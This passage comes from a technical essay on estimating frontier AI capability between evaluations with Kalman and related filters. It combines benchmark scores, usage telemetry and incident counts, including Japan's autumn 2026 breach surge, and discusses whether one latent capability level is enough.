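The same thing seems to happen in the wider software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases (finished versions for others to use) by only 30%. Releases probably rose less because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but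 their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise.

An evaluator therefore has to decide where along this chain to take the reading. With a slope of 0.1, the 17-fold rise in lines of code would give 29 points, while the rise in releases would give 3. Each measure needs its own slope, which is unlikely to stay constant once review becomes the bottleneck. The figures also reflect adoption, since a developer who starts using an agent this month will write more code even if no model has improved since last year. But Demirer and colleagues found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches, so the data contain some information about capability too.

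Anthropic's code output gives a rough estimate of the slope. Kwa notes that output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when Mythos Preview became available to staff. That is a rise of 0.84 in the natural logarithm. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index, which would make the slope 0.105 per point. This is close to the 0.1 in the running example, but it is weak support because staff had wide access to the model for only the last five weeks of that quarter. Either output in those weeks was extraordinary or much of the rise had another cause, such as people learning to use the agents they already had, and one jump isn't enough to tell which.

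### Who counts incidents, and when

Incident data can provide evidence of real harm, which telemetry can't. But outsiders do most of the counting, and they use different definitions.

Two public collections cover AI incidents in general. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, mostly based on news articles, and its editors group articles about the same event. It includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's incident monitor finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. In both, the chance that an incident is recorded depends heavily on how interesting journalists find it. Coverage of a new kind of attack may start wide and fall to almost nothing by the fiftieth case.

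Legal reporting requirements don't depend on press coverage, but they are narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, most of which by definition involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Japan requires companies to report leaks of personal data, whether or not AI was involved.

| Source | What it counts | Time allowed |
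|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses involving AI | No deadline; usually follows a news story |
| OECD monitor | AI incidents in the news | No deadline; follows the news |
| EU code | Serious incidents involving a signatory's model | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
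| Japan | Leaks of personal data | 3 to 5 days |

The deadlines in Japan and California, like those in the EU, start only when the company discovers the incident. A company that finds an intruder after four months and reports it three days later has met the Japanese deadline, but for tracking, the four-month delay matters much more than the three-day one.

The definition of an incident can exclude the most informative events. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) mentions that models from four developers, including OpenAI and Google, got into real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials. A count limited to serious harm might include none of these cases, though each is evidence of what a model can do. Counting them brings back the problem of exposure, because developers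 who run more security evaluations will have more of these accidents.

### The intrusions of autumn 2026

An incident count can change a lot in a few weeks, as Japan's did in the autumn. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 breach reports a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the count at 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, a rise from an average of 10 a day to 52.

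With a slope of 0.1 and constant exposure, a fivefold rise implies 16 points of progress, or fifteen months of drift in the running example. Poisson noise would account for less than one point of that. A tracker using these assumptions would have reported with high confidence that AI systems had crossed the danger threshold in the first half of October.

Many of the attackers probably did use AI, according to *Double Trouble*, but the Japanese figures don't show how many. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined a similar rise and found that attacks had become cheaper and more frequent largely because hacking software was widely available and attackers could combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide unauthorised access to commercial models.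 The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

In the count model, exposure had gone up, because there were more attackers and each could try more targets. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecast this pattern, with AI raising the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks and leaving the attackers' goals much as they were. Exposure and capability are not completely separate here, because when an open model becomes good enough to run an attack, the best model that anyone can use cheaply has become more capable. An evaluator tracking that level has some reason to raise the estimate after such an autumn, though by far less than 16 points. The Japanese breaches are almost no evidence about the capability of a company's best unreleased model.

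British officials were also slow to see the rise. On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts still had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising markedly since September. These statements don't contradict each other, because they concern slightly different things, but a tracker that relied on them would have shown nothing unusual until about two months after the rise began.

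A week later, on 1 December, the agency did announce a jump in capability, in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The evidence came from a test in which two models solved the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). So incident counts rose sharply over the autumn for reasons that had little to do with new capability, and an evaluation revealed the jump in capability when it happened.

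### Clustered and late reports

The Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent, which is badly wrong for breaches. On 13 November attackers broke into KARTE, an information distribution service run by the Japanese company Plaid. According to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), this one attack led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, more than the 2,094 reports the regulator received between April and mid-October. Yet a private research firm, MM Research Institute, counted only 237 breaches in Japan in the whole of November, so it clearly didn't count each affected company separately. Counting victims instead of attacks would make the November total about ten times larger.

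Statisticians call a count overdispersed when it varies more than a Poisson count with the same mean. Suppose there are on average 100 attacks a month. Each has a 1% chance of hitting a shared supplier and producing 200 reports, and otherwise produces one. The expected number of reports is 299 a month, with a standard deviation of 200, whereas a Poisson count with that mean would have a standard deviation of 17.

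| | Standard deviation of the count | R | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson assumption | 17 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| With clustering | 200 | 45 | 0.14 |

A filter that assumed Poisson noise would give this reading about seven times the weight it should. Even the corrected variance is only a rough guide, because the errors look nothing like a bell curve. There are about 100 reports in a month when no supplier is attacked, and one such attack raises the total to 300. At a slope of 0.1, that difference looks like an 11-point rise in capability, even though no one's capability has changed. If the data allow it, grouping the reports by attack and counting the attacks is much better.

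Grouping does not remove variation that affects every attack at once, such as a month in which a new hacking tool spreads. A common way to allow for it is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

λ + λ² / k

where a smaller k means larger swings. Under the Poisson assumption R shrinks towards zero as the count grows. Here it never falls below 1 / (b² k). With k at 4, that minimum is 25, however many thousands of incidents the evaluator collects.

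Delay causes a different error, which always makes the latest count too low. If 40% of a month's incidents reach the database by the end of that month, 100 incidents first appear as 40. An evaluator who treats 40 as the full count will see a fall of 9 points, and the error will recur every month because the latest month is always incomplete. Since delay lowers the chance of recording, the evaluator can include the 0.4 in q and recover an estimate of 100. This estimate is noisier than one from a complete count, with R at 2.5 instead of 1.

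The correction depends on knowing what share of incidents has been reported so far. That share rises after a wave of well-publicised attacks, because companies look harder for intruders and report them sooner. If 60 of 100 incidents were reported in the first month and the evaluator still assumed 40%, the estimate would be 150 instead of 100, which would look like 4 points of progress. Telemetry can also be delayed. Anthropic warned in September that its indicators of research acceleration lag somewhat, so it would struggle to measure a very recent speed-up.

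### Why no incidents means little

For the most dangerous capabilities, the incident count is usually zero. A count of zero is reassuring when the harm is common. If a model above the threshold would cause ten recorded incidents on average in three months, it would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of causing none, so a count of zero would almost prove that the model is below the threshold.

The calculation is very different for something like an attack on a power grid, which few people want to carry out and which takes long preparation. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that a model above it would lead to an average of 0.1 such attacks in three months, or one every two and a half years. If the model has crossed the threshold, there is still a 90% chance of seeing no attacks in three months. Three months without an attack therefore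 lower the probability that it has crossed only from 10% to 9.1%. If investigators would recognise the model's part in only half of such attacks, the probability falls only to 9.6%.

At the usual 95% level, a count of zero rules out only an expected recorded count above 3. If one incident in five is recorded, the expected number of incidents could still be as high as 15. Zero also has no logarithm, so the filter can't use the log link to convert the count into a level and has to use the Poisson probabilities directly.

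Restricting a dangerous model reduces its exposure, so an incident count of zero is less informative just when capability is highest. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work. If nobody had used it in an attack, the reason could have been that the restriction worked or that nobody had tried to get around it, so the zero would not have been evidence that the model was too weak to help an attacker.

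But a single confirmed incident can outweigh years without one. Suppose there is also a 1% chance in any three months that investigators attribute an attack to a model that could not have carried it out. In the power grid example, one attributed attack would raise the probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 10% to 54%.

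## Combining readings that differ in kind and timing

Three months after a scheduled evaluation, an evaluator may have a benchmark score from last week, daily usage figures and an incident count for an earlier month. The filter can use all of these without first merging them into one index. Each reading needs a date, an error variance and an equation that links it to the latent level. The calculations below assume that the errors in different readings are independent. The next section covers why this may not hold.

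### A row for each reading

The equation for reading i is

zᵢ = cᵢ + Hᵢ x + vᵢ

The constant cᵢ sets the reading's zero point. The sensitivity Hᵢ is how much the reading changes for each point of latent level, and the noise vᵢ has variance Rᵢ. In a filter with several readings, each equation is one row of a matrix, and each row can have its own units.

Suppose three readings arrive in month three of the running example. The benchmark score is 105, as before. In the developer's logs, the jobs its agents finish without help are half a doubling longer than at the evaluation. If job length doubles every 3.6 months and the level drifts by 1.1 points a month, each point corresponds to about 0.25 doublings. The incident count has doubled with no change in exposure, and its logarithm rises by 0.1 for each point.

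| Reading | Unit | H | R | Level it implies | Precision, H²/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Index points | 1 | 9 | 105.0 | 0.1111 |
| Length of finished jobs | Doublings | 0.25 | 1 | 102.0 | 0.0625 |
| Incident count | Natural logarithm | 0.1 | 0.36 | 106.9 | 0.0278 |

The units of the reading cancel in H²/R, so the precisions in the last column are comparable, and they add:

1/P = 1/P⁻ + H₁²/R₁ + H₂²/R₂ + H₃²/R₃

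The prediction of 103.3 has a variance of 7 and so a precision of 0.1429. The four precisions add up to 0.3443, which makes the new variance 2.9. The new estimate is 103.9, the average of the four implied levels weighted by precision. The prediction gets 41% of the weight, the benchmark 32%, the job lengths 18% and the incident count 8%. Four incident counts of this quality would supply as much information as the one benchmark score.

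The evaluator doesn't have to process the readings together. With independent errors, the filter can take them one at a time, using each result as the prediction for the next update, and the order makes no difference to the result:

| Benchmark first | Estimate | Variance | Benchmark last | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 103.3 | 7.0 | Prediction | 103.3 | 7.0 |
| Benchmark | 104.0 | 3.9 | Incident count | 103.9 | 5.9 |
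| Job lengths | 103.6 | 3.2 | Job lengths | 103.4 | 4.3 |
| Incident count | 103.9 | 2.9 | Benchmark | 103.9 | 2.9 |

The benchmark lowers the variance by 3.1 when it comes first and by only 1.4 when it comes last, although it contains the same information either way. An evaluator deciding which readings to pay for should therefore compare their precisions, not how much each one reduced the variance.

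### Daily, monthly and irregular readings

Readings rarely arrive at regular intervals. If Δ months have passed since the last update, the prediction is

m⁻ = m + d Δ

P⁻ = P + Q Δ

Ten days after the scheduled evaluation, for example, the estimate is 100.4 with a variance of 4.3.

If some readings are daily, it is simpler to run the whole filter in daily steps and treat the other readings as missing on most days. *Real-Time Measurement of Business Conditions* (Aruoba, Diebold and Scotti, 2008) does this for the American economy. On days when only some readings are available, its filter uses only the rows for those readings. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) gets the same effect by giving a missing reading an infinite variance, which makes its precision zero.

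A benchmark score measures the level on the day of the test, but a monthly incident count depends on the level throughout the month. The evaluator should compare a reading that covers a whole period with the average level expected over that period. Suppose the reading of 105 in month three were an average over the three months since the evaluation. The evaluator should then compare it with the expected average of 101.65 instead of the 103.3 expected at the end, which makes the forecast error 3.35 points instead of 1.7.

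The gain also changes. The average level has a variance of 5, which is the evaluation's variance of 4 plus a third of the 3 that process noise adds by the end. Its covariance with the final level is 5.5, so the gain is 5.5 / (5 + 9), or 0.39, and the filter's estimate is 104.6 with a variance of 4.8. Treating the average as a snapshot would have given an estimate of 104.0 with a variance of 3.9, both of which are too low.

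To automate this, the filter can track a running total alongside the level:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

The running total resets to zero at the start of each period. On the last day, the filter compares the reading with the total divided by the number of days, and the covariance between the total and the level determines how far the level moves. For a count, this treats the logarithm of the monthly total as an average of the daily logarithms, which is accurate enough when the level moves by only a point or so. Aruoba and colleagues instead stored the level for every day of the quarter, which gave their filter 93 variables. The current version of their index, described in the Philadelphia Fed's *ADS technical documentation*, uses running totals. It enters each figure on the last day of the period the figure covers and leaves the other days blank.

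Aruoba and colleagues point out that errors in successive totals remain uncorrelated, which is true because the periods don't overlap. But many dashboards show an average over the past 30 days and update it daily. Two successive values share 29 days of data, so an evaluator who fed every value to the filter would count each day's data about thirty times. It is better to use the daily figures, or one average a month.

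### Readings that arrive late

Some readings arrive late. Suppose an outside laboratory tests the model in month one but delivers its result, 103 with a variance of 9, in month three, just after the evaluator has processed the benchmark score of 105. The result should raise the current estimate of 104.0, because it is evidence that the level in month one was higher than the filter's estimate of 101.1. Treating it as a current reading would instead lower the estimate to 103.7.

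The evaluator can get the right answer by going back to month one, adding the reading and running the filter forward again:

| | Estimate in month 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Without the late result | 104.0 | 3.9 |
| Late result treated as current | 103.7 | 2.7 |
| Late result entered in month 1 | 104.4 | 3.3 |

*Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses this method to follow other cars on a track. Its software saves the estimates and readings after every cycle. When a late reading arrives, the software returns to the last estimate from before that reading was taken and processes all readings since then in time order. *To Compute or not to Compute?* (2022) also sorts readings by when the sensor took them and predicts across the gaps. A capability tracker has so few readings that the evaluator can rerun the tracker from the last scheduled evaluation.

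When rerunning the filter is impractical, engineers can use other methods. *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design* (2025) describes one for plants that turn farm waste into biogas, where some samples take time to analyse. When someone takes a sample, the filter copies the current estimate and tracks how the copy's error correlates with the error in the estimate as it changes. When the laboratory result arrives, the filter uses it to update both, then discards the copy. Each outstanding sample has its own copy, so the results can come back in any order.

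Other formulas update the current estimate directly. Bar-Shalom (2000), in *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking*, explains why these are harder to derive than a forward prediction. Future process noise is independent of the current level, but past process noise is not, because it helped produce that level. So the evaluator can't estimate the level in month one by subtracting two months of drift from the current estimate and adding two months of process variance. *Weighted Information Filtering, Smoothing, and Out-of-Sequence Measurement Processing* (2020) notes that an exact method's result depends on the time each reading describes, not on when it arrived.

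A late reading affects the current estimate less as newer readings come in. With quarterly benchmarks in the running example, a reading that arrives a year late moves the current estimate only about a tenth as far as it would have moved the estimate a year earlier. Engineers often save storage by setting a maximum delay and ignoring anything older, and *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023) offers a way to choose that delay. A capability tracker doesn't need to save storage, and old readings still help show when the level rose.

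When an incident count grows as reports come in, the evaluator should replace the old count with the new one and rerun the filter. Adding the new count as a separate reading would count most of the incidents twice. The evaluator should also save each version of the estimate so that people can later check what the tracker showed when a decision was made. Aruoba and colleagues compared six versions of their index from April to August 2008 and found that new data could change it substantially.

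Later readings also improve estimates for earlier months, a process called smoothing. In the running example, the score of 105 in month three raises the estimate for month one from 101.1 to 101.6 and lowers its variance from 5 to 3.4. An evaluator deciding what to do today needs the filtered estimate, but the smoothed one is better for working out afterwards when a model crossed a threshold.

### When the relation is curved

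Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, and incident counts follow a Poisson distribution. The extended Kalman filter handles such readings by replacing the curve with a straight line that touches it at the forecast. The slope of the line becomes H, and the rest of the update is unchanged.

This lets the filter use even a perfect score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard questions, a difficulty of 75 and a slope of 0.1, and the model answers all of them correctly in month three. The forecast of 103.3 corresponds to a score of 94.4%, so the forecast error is 5.6 percentage points. At that point the curve rises by about 0.53 percentage points for each point of level. If luck on individual questions is the only noise, the filter arrives at these values:

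| Method | Estimate | Variance | Probability of being above 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 106.2 | 5.1 | 4.4% |
| Exact calculation | 106.3 | 5.4 | 5.8% |

The straight line puts the estimate off by less than 0.2 points, but it makes the probability of having crossed the danger threshold about a quarter too low. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) mentions that the filter can draw a new line at the updated estimate and repeat the calculation. Doing so here brings the variance to 5.5. Repetition helps most when a reading is far from the forecast, but the order of the readings can then affect the result slightly, because each one changes where the next line touches its curve.

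The extended filter can also use an incident count of zero. If the evaluator expected 0.1 attacks, and the logarithm of the rate rises by 0.1 for each point, seeing none lowers the estimate by only 0.07 points.

A particle filter doesn't require linear relationships or normally distributed noise. It starts with thousands of guesses at the capability level, called particles, and moves each one forward by the drift plus a random amount of process noise. When a reading arrives, the filter weights each guess by the probability of that reading if the guess were right. It then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights. If the evaluator assumed heavy-tailed noise, the guesses could split into two groups after a surprising score such as 119.3. The disadvantage is that the results vary a little from run to run.

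For a single latent level, a grid is easier still. The evaluator divides the scale into small steps, calculates a probability for each step and updates all the probabilities with Bayes' rule. This is one way to do the exact calculation in the table.

The most flexible approach is to fit the whole series at once by Bayesian simulation. The evaluator gives every unknown (the level in each month, the drift, Q, R and the sensitivities) a prior distribution, meaning a range of plausible values. A computer draws thousands of complete histories that are consistent with the priors and the readings. The share of histories in which the level is now above 110 is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. This probability allows for uncertainty about Q and R, whereas a Kalman filter treats both as known. Late readings need no special treatment because the computer refits the whole series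 whenever a reading arrives.

### The case for the simple filter

Computing time is no reason to avoid these methods. Aruoba and colleagues fitted their model to 16,397 days of data. A single pass through the data took about 20 seconds, and the fit needed many passes. A capability tracker with a few dozen readings would rarely need more than a few minutes, even for a full simulation.

The better argument for the simple filter is that it seems to lose little accuracy. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, compared methods for estimating the changing skills of players and teams. They set the parameters of each method on three years of results and tested its predictions on the next year. Lower scores are better:

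| Method | Tennis | Football | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.635 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| Particle filter | 0.639 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Grid | 0.636 | 0.961 | 0.976 |

No method was consistently best, and the differences are tiny. By contrast, TrueSkill2, another bell-curve method, scored 0.668 on tennis. Duffield and colleagues suspect that its parameter search went wrong. In that test, poor parameters hurt predictions far more than the choice of filter did, which suggests that an evaluator should spend more effort on choosing Q and R than on replacing the Kalman filter. But the test measured typical predictions, and a safety tracker also has to estimate the probability of rare events, where the bell curve is least reliable.

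The simple filter is also easier to audit. It produces a forecast, a forecast error and a gain for every reading, and a regulator could check each step with a calculator. In a full simulation, a new reading can change every estimate at once, including how noisy the old readings were. This is often statistically correct, but it makes changes in the capability estimate harder to explain. A few dozen readings also contain little information about details such as how heavy the tails of the noise are, so estimates of those details would come mainly from the evaluator's priors.

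An evaluator can reasonably use the extended Kalman filter for the running record and fit the full model every few months as a check. If the two give very different probabilities that the capability has crossed the threshold, the evaluator should find out why before relying on the lower one.

### Nowcasting the economy

Central banks have a similar problem with gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. Official figures are quarterly and come out after the quarter has ended, but dozens of other releases about jobs, prices, factories and business confidence arrive in the meantime. Economists use this data to estimate current conditions, which they call nowcasting.

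Giannone and colleagues used about 200 monthly US series, starting in 1982 and published in 35 releases a month. They summarised the series with two common factors, which correspond to the latent level here, and estimated the factors with a Kalman smoother that can handle series ending at different dates. They tested their nowcasts of GDP growth from 1995 to 2004 using only data that would have been published by each date, though in its later, revised form.

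On average, the nowcasts became more accurate over the quarter. But in the first month they were less accurate than assuming constant growth, and they became more accurate than that only after the employment report in the second month. How early data came out mattered a great deal. A survey of businesses by the Philadelphia Fed improved the nowcast more than industrial production, which measures output directly but comes out later, when other releases have already supplied most of its information. For a capability tracker, this favours running a quick, rough benchmark on every new model over a better one that takes two months.

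Aruoba and colleagues used only four series: a daily interest-rate spread, weekly claims for unemployment benefits, monthly employment and quarterly GDP. Adding the weekly claims to the monthly and quarterly data changed their estimates considerably, but the daily spread made almost no difference. Nobody observes the true state of the economy, "even ex post", so they used artificial data to test whether the weekly data made the estimates more accurate. In the simulation, the weekly data cut the mean squared error from 0.45 to 0.07. That is a best case, since the artificial data followed the model's own equations.

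An AI tracker shares this difficulty, and it also lacks the long record that nowcasters have. Giannone and colleagues could compare their nowcasts with 40 quarters of official GDP figures. Checking a tracker against a scheduled evaluation every six months would take 20 years to produce as many comparisons, and by then the models and the tests would have changed greatly. Even a long record doesn't guarantee that a model will stay reliable, since the New York Fed suspended its nowcasting model during the pandemic.

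### Skill ratings as Kalman filters

Chess ratings are closer in form to a capability tracker, because they estimate an ability that changes over time from noisy results. In the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, a player's rating changes after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In the Elo rating system, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two players' ratings. Elo's rating update is the update step of a Kalman filter with a fixed number in place of the gain. Szczecinski and Tihon derive it by simplifying an approximate Kalman filter for all players in three stages. They drop the correlations between players' errors, then give everyone the same constant variance, and finally ignore the curvature of the S-shaped function. Glicko, a later rating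 system, stops after the first stage. It keeps a variance for each player, which grows while the player is inactive, just as a tracker's variance grows between readings.

Chess officials approximate this by hand, setting K at 40, 20 or 10 depending on a player's experience, so that ratings move faster when less evidence supports them. In the chess test by Duffield and colleagues, a version of Elo that allows for draws scored 1.001, clearly worse than the extended Kalman filter's 0.972. On tennis, the two scored almost the same.

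Szczecinski and Tihon found even smaller differences in team sports. In the second half of the season, the Kalman-style and Elo-style methods scored the same for ice hockey, at 0.678, and nearly the same for English football, at 0.974 and 0.976. They attributed this to noise in the results, which hides the advantage of a better filter. But in the 2009–10 football season, the Kalman-style ratings came close to their final values after about 50 days, while the Elo-style ratings took about 200. A capability tracker that was 150 days slower would be dangerous, even though its forecasts might look almost as good as a faster tracker's.

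Rating systems can tolerate this because their main purpose is to predict matches, which are frequent. Each English football team plays 38 league games a season, whereas a quarterly benchmark supplies four readings a year. Predicting a match also requires only the difference between the players' ratings. If every chess player improved equally, the ratings would not change and the predictions would still be right. But a danger threshold is an absolute level, so a tracker built only on comparisons between current models could miss a rise they all shared.

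## Whether the readings are independent and share one level

The calculations so far have assumed that every reading depends on the same latent level, and that the errors in different readings are unrelated. These are separate assumptions. In the equation for reading i,

zᵢ = cᵢ + Hᵢ x + vᵢ

the first means that the same x appears in every row. The second means that the noise terms vᵢ are unrelated once x is fixed, which statisticians call conditional independence. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, assume it in their own model of benchmark scores and call it standard.

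To test the second assumption, an evaluator has to subtract what the latent level explains from each reading and check whether the remaining errors are correlated. Correlation between the readings themselves isn't evidence of a problem, because good readings of the same level should rise and fall together. Suppose models' latent levels have a variance of 16, and two benchmarks each add independent noise with a variance of 9. The scores will have a correlation of 16 / (16 + 9), or 0.64, although their errors are unrelated.

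A missing level can look like a shared error. If two coding benchmarks depend partly on a coding ability that the filter leaves out, a model that is unusually good at coding will score above the forecast on both. Coding ability counts as a second level if the threshold concerns cyberattacks, because it is part of the danger, but as a shared error if the threshold concerns general capability.

### Evidence for one level

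A single number predicts most benchmark scores well. The capability score of Ho and colleagues explains 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on average across all benchmarks with more than 25. It also predicts METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks, explaining 85% of the variation in their logarithm, against a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Ho and colleagues chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative, and it was, but they don't believe that one number fully describes a model.

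Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reached a similar result with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. That sum captured about half of the variation. The twelve most heavily weighted benchmarks all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single subject dominated.

The pattern also holds for older and smaller models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between two kinds of puzzle was 0.64, partly because larger models tend to do better at everything. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average was still 0.48, so among models of the same size, those that do better on one kind of puzzle tend to do better on the others.

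But such correlations exaggerate how well one level would work in a tracker. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. For example, suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that both rise by 13.6 points a year, and that models scatter around each trend independently with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between the two abilities would be 0.94 among models released evenly over four years, but only 0.19 among models released within six months of each other. A tracker has to follow changes over a few months, so an evaluator should check correlations among recent models before relying on a single level.

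### Evidence for several levels

Epoch AI also found a second, much smaller component, of borderline statistical significance. Its weights were positive for tasks in which the model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative for vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

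Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the first component is so large. There may be one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything, or there may be many unrelated abilities that developers work on all at once because customers want them all. Both explain today's scores equally well. In the second case, however, a single level works only as long as developers keep improving everything together, and it would fail for a model trained for one purpose.

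Anthropic may already have such a model. In its CoBench test, a model looks for the causes of past faults using a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents, and another model grades the answer. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, one of the two internal models that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. At a slope of 0.1, Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 corresponds to about 5 points of capability, or more than four months of drift in the running example. thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately gave Model 2 few general skills because of its purpose. If so, a general index would understate the capability of the model that matters most for automated research.

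The other differences between CoBench and the AECI are weaker evidence. Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview on CoBench but 2.4 points above it on the AECI. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench but 1.25 points above it on the AECI, a gap much smaller than the error bars. Noise could easily have caused both reversals. In the second case, Anthropic also suspects a problem with the test, because its staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. One possible reason is that Mythos 5.1 runs shorter investigations on the same token budget, which would be an error in elicitation rather than a difference in ability.

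Statistical studies disagree about how many levels there are. *ADELE technical blog* mentions one that found three factors and another that found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that aren't diverse enough. In Kearns's data, a standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles shared. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. But size explains only about half of it, and it predicted scores on new kinds of puzzle much less accurately than capability estimates did.

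When Kearns allowed for the S-shaped relation between ability and score, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The split was almost the same whether or not the analysis included model size, so allowing for the S-shape seems to have caused it. The first factor rises in small models and the third mainly in the largest. A single ability tested at three levels of difficulty might produce much the same pattern, so the split is not strong evidence for three separate abilities.

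*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits four abilities, labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. Part of that improvement probably comes from including human test-takers, because some puzzles are easy for humans but hard for AI models, and a single scale can't represent that pattern.

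The data were also too sparse to identify four abilities on their own, since only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people on every skill and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The second assumption builds expected improvement into the estimates, so an evaluator who used them as readings would count that improvement twice, because the filter's drift already includes it.

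### Does a general level track a specific danger?

For cyberattacks, the general level can be badly misleading, as the Firefox results for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 showed. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is even wider, with success rates of 98.0% and 52.4%. Each model had five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash. Even counting the five attempts at each kind as one, the gap is about six standard deviations, so luck can't explain it.

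Cybersecurity doesn't have a single level either. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which uses real open-source software, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were almost equally good at finding vulnerabilities, with some success in 78.7% and 79.4% of trials respectively. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets and Opus 5 on only 4. The models differ mostly in the last steps of an attack, so a tracker that used vulnerability finding as its reading would have missed the difference.

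Automated research has a similar split. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. The model was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that it was especially strong where feedback is clear and plentiful, and suspected that much AI research depends more on judgement. METR also thought Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks like the competition, in which case the result would be even weaker evidence of its ability at research in general.

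In biology, Anthropic found modest gains over Mythos 5 on its automated tests, but no significant improvement in the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold for helping to develop new weapons. These included a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

A danger that requires several abilities at once is limited by the weakest of them. In item response theory, a statistical model is compensatory if a strong skill can make up for a weak one, and a Kalman filter that adds up several levels is compensatory too. Non-compensatory models are hard to fit. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried one, and it didn't converge. The evaluator can instead track the weakest ability and treat rapid gains in the others as less urgent.

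The general level is still informative about a specific danger if the evaluator allows for the gap between them. Suppose the dangerous ability in the running example differs from the general level by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. After the benchmark score of 105, the general level has a variance of 3.9, so the dangerous ability has a variance of 3.9 + 9 = 12.9. The chance that it is above 110 is then about 5%, compared with 0.1% if the two levels are identical. Additional general benchmarks can reduce only the 3.9, so the variance of the dangerous ability cannot fall below 9 however many are run.

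### Why errors move together

Even if all the readings do depend on one level, their errors can have common causes:

| Shared cause | Readings it moves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Scores on tests with problems in common | One leak or wrong answer key affects them all |
| Elicitation | Scores from one round of testing | Poor tools or a small budget lower every score |
| Developer | Scores on skills that the developer favours | A specialised model looks more capable overall |
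| Grading model | Benchmark scores and session success rates | A more lenient grader raises both |
| User growth | Usage, filter flags and incident counts | More people produce more of everything |
| News coverage | Usage and incident counts | Publicity attracts users and prompts more reports |

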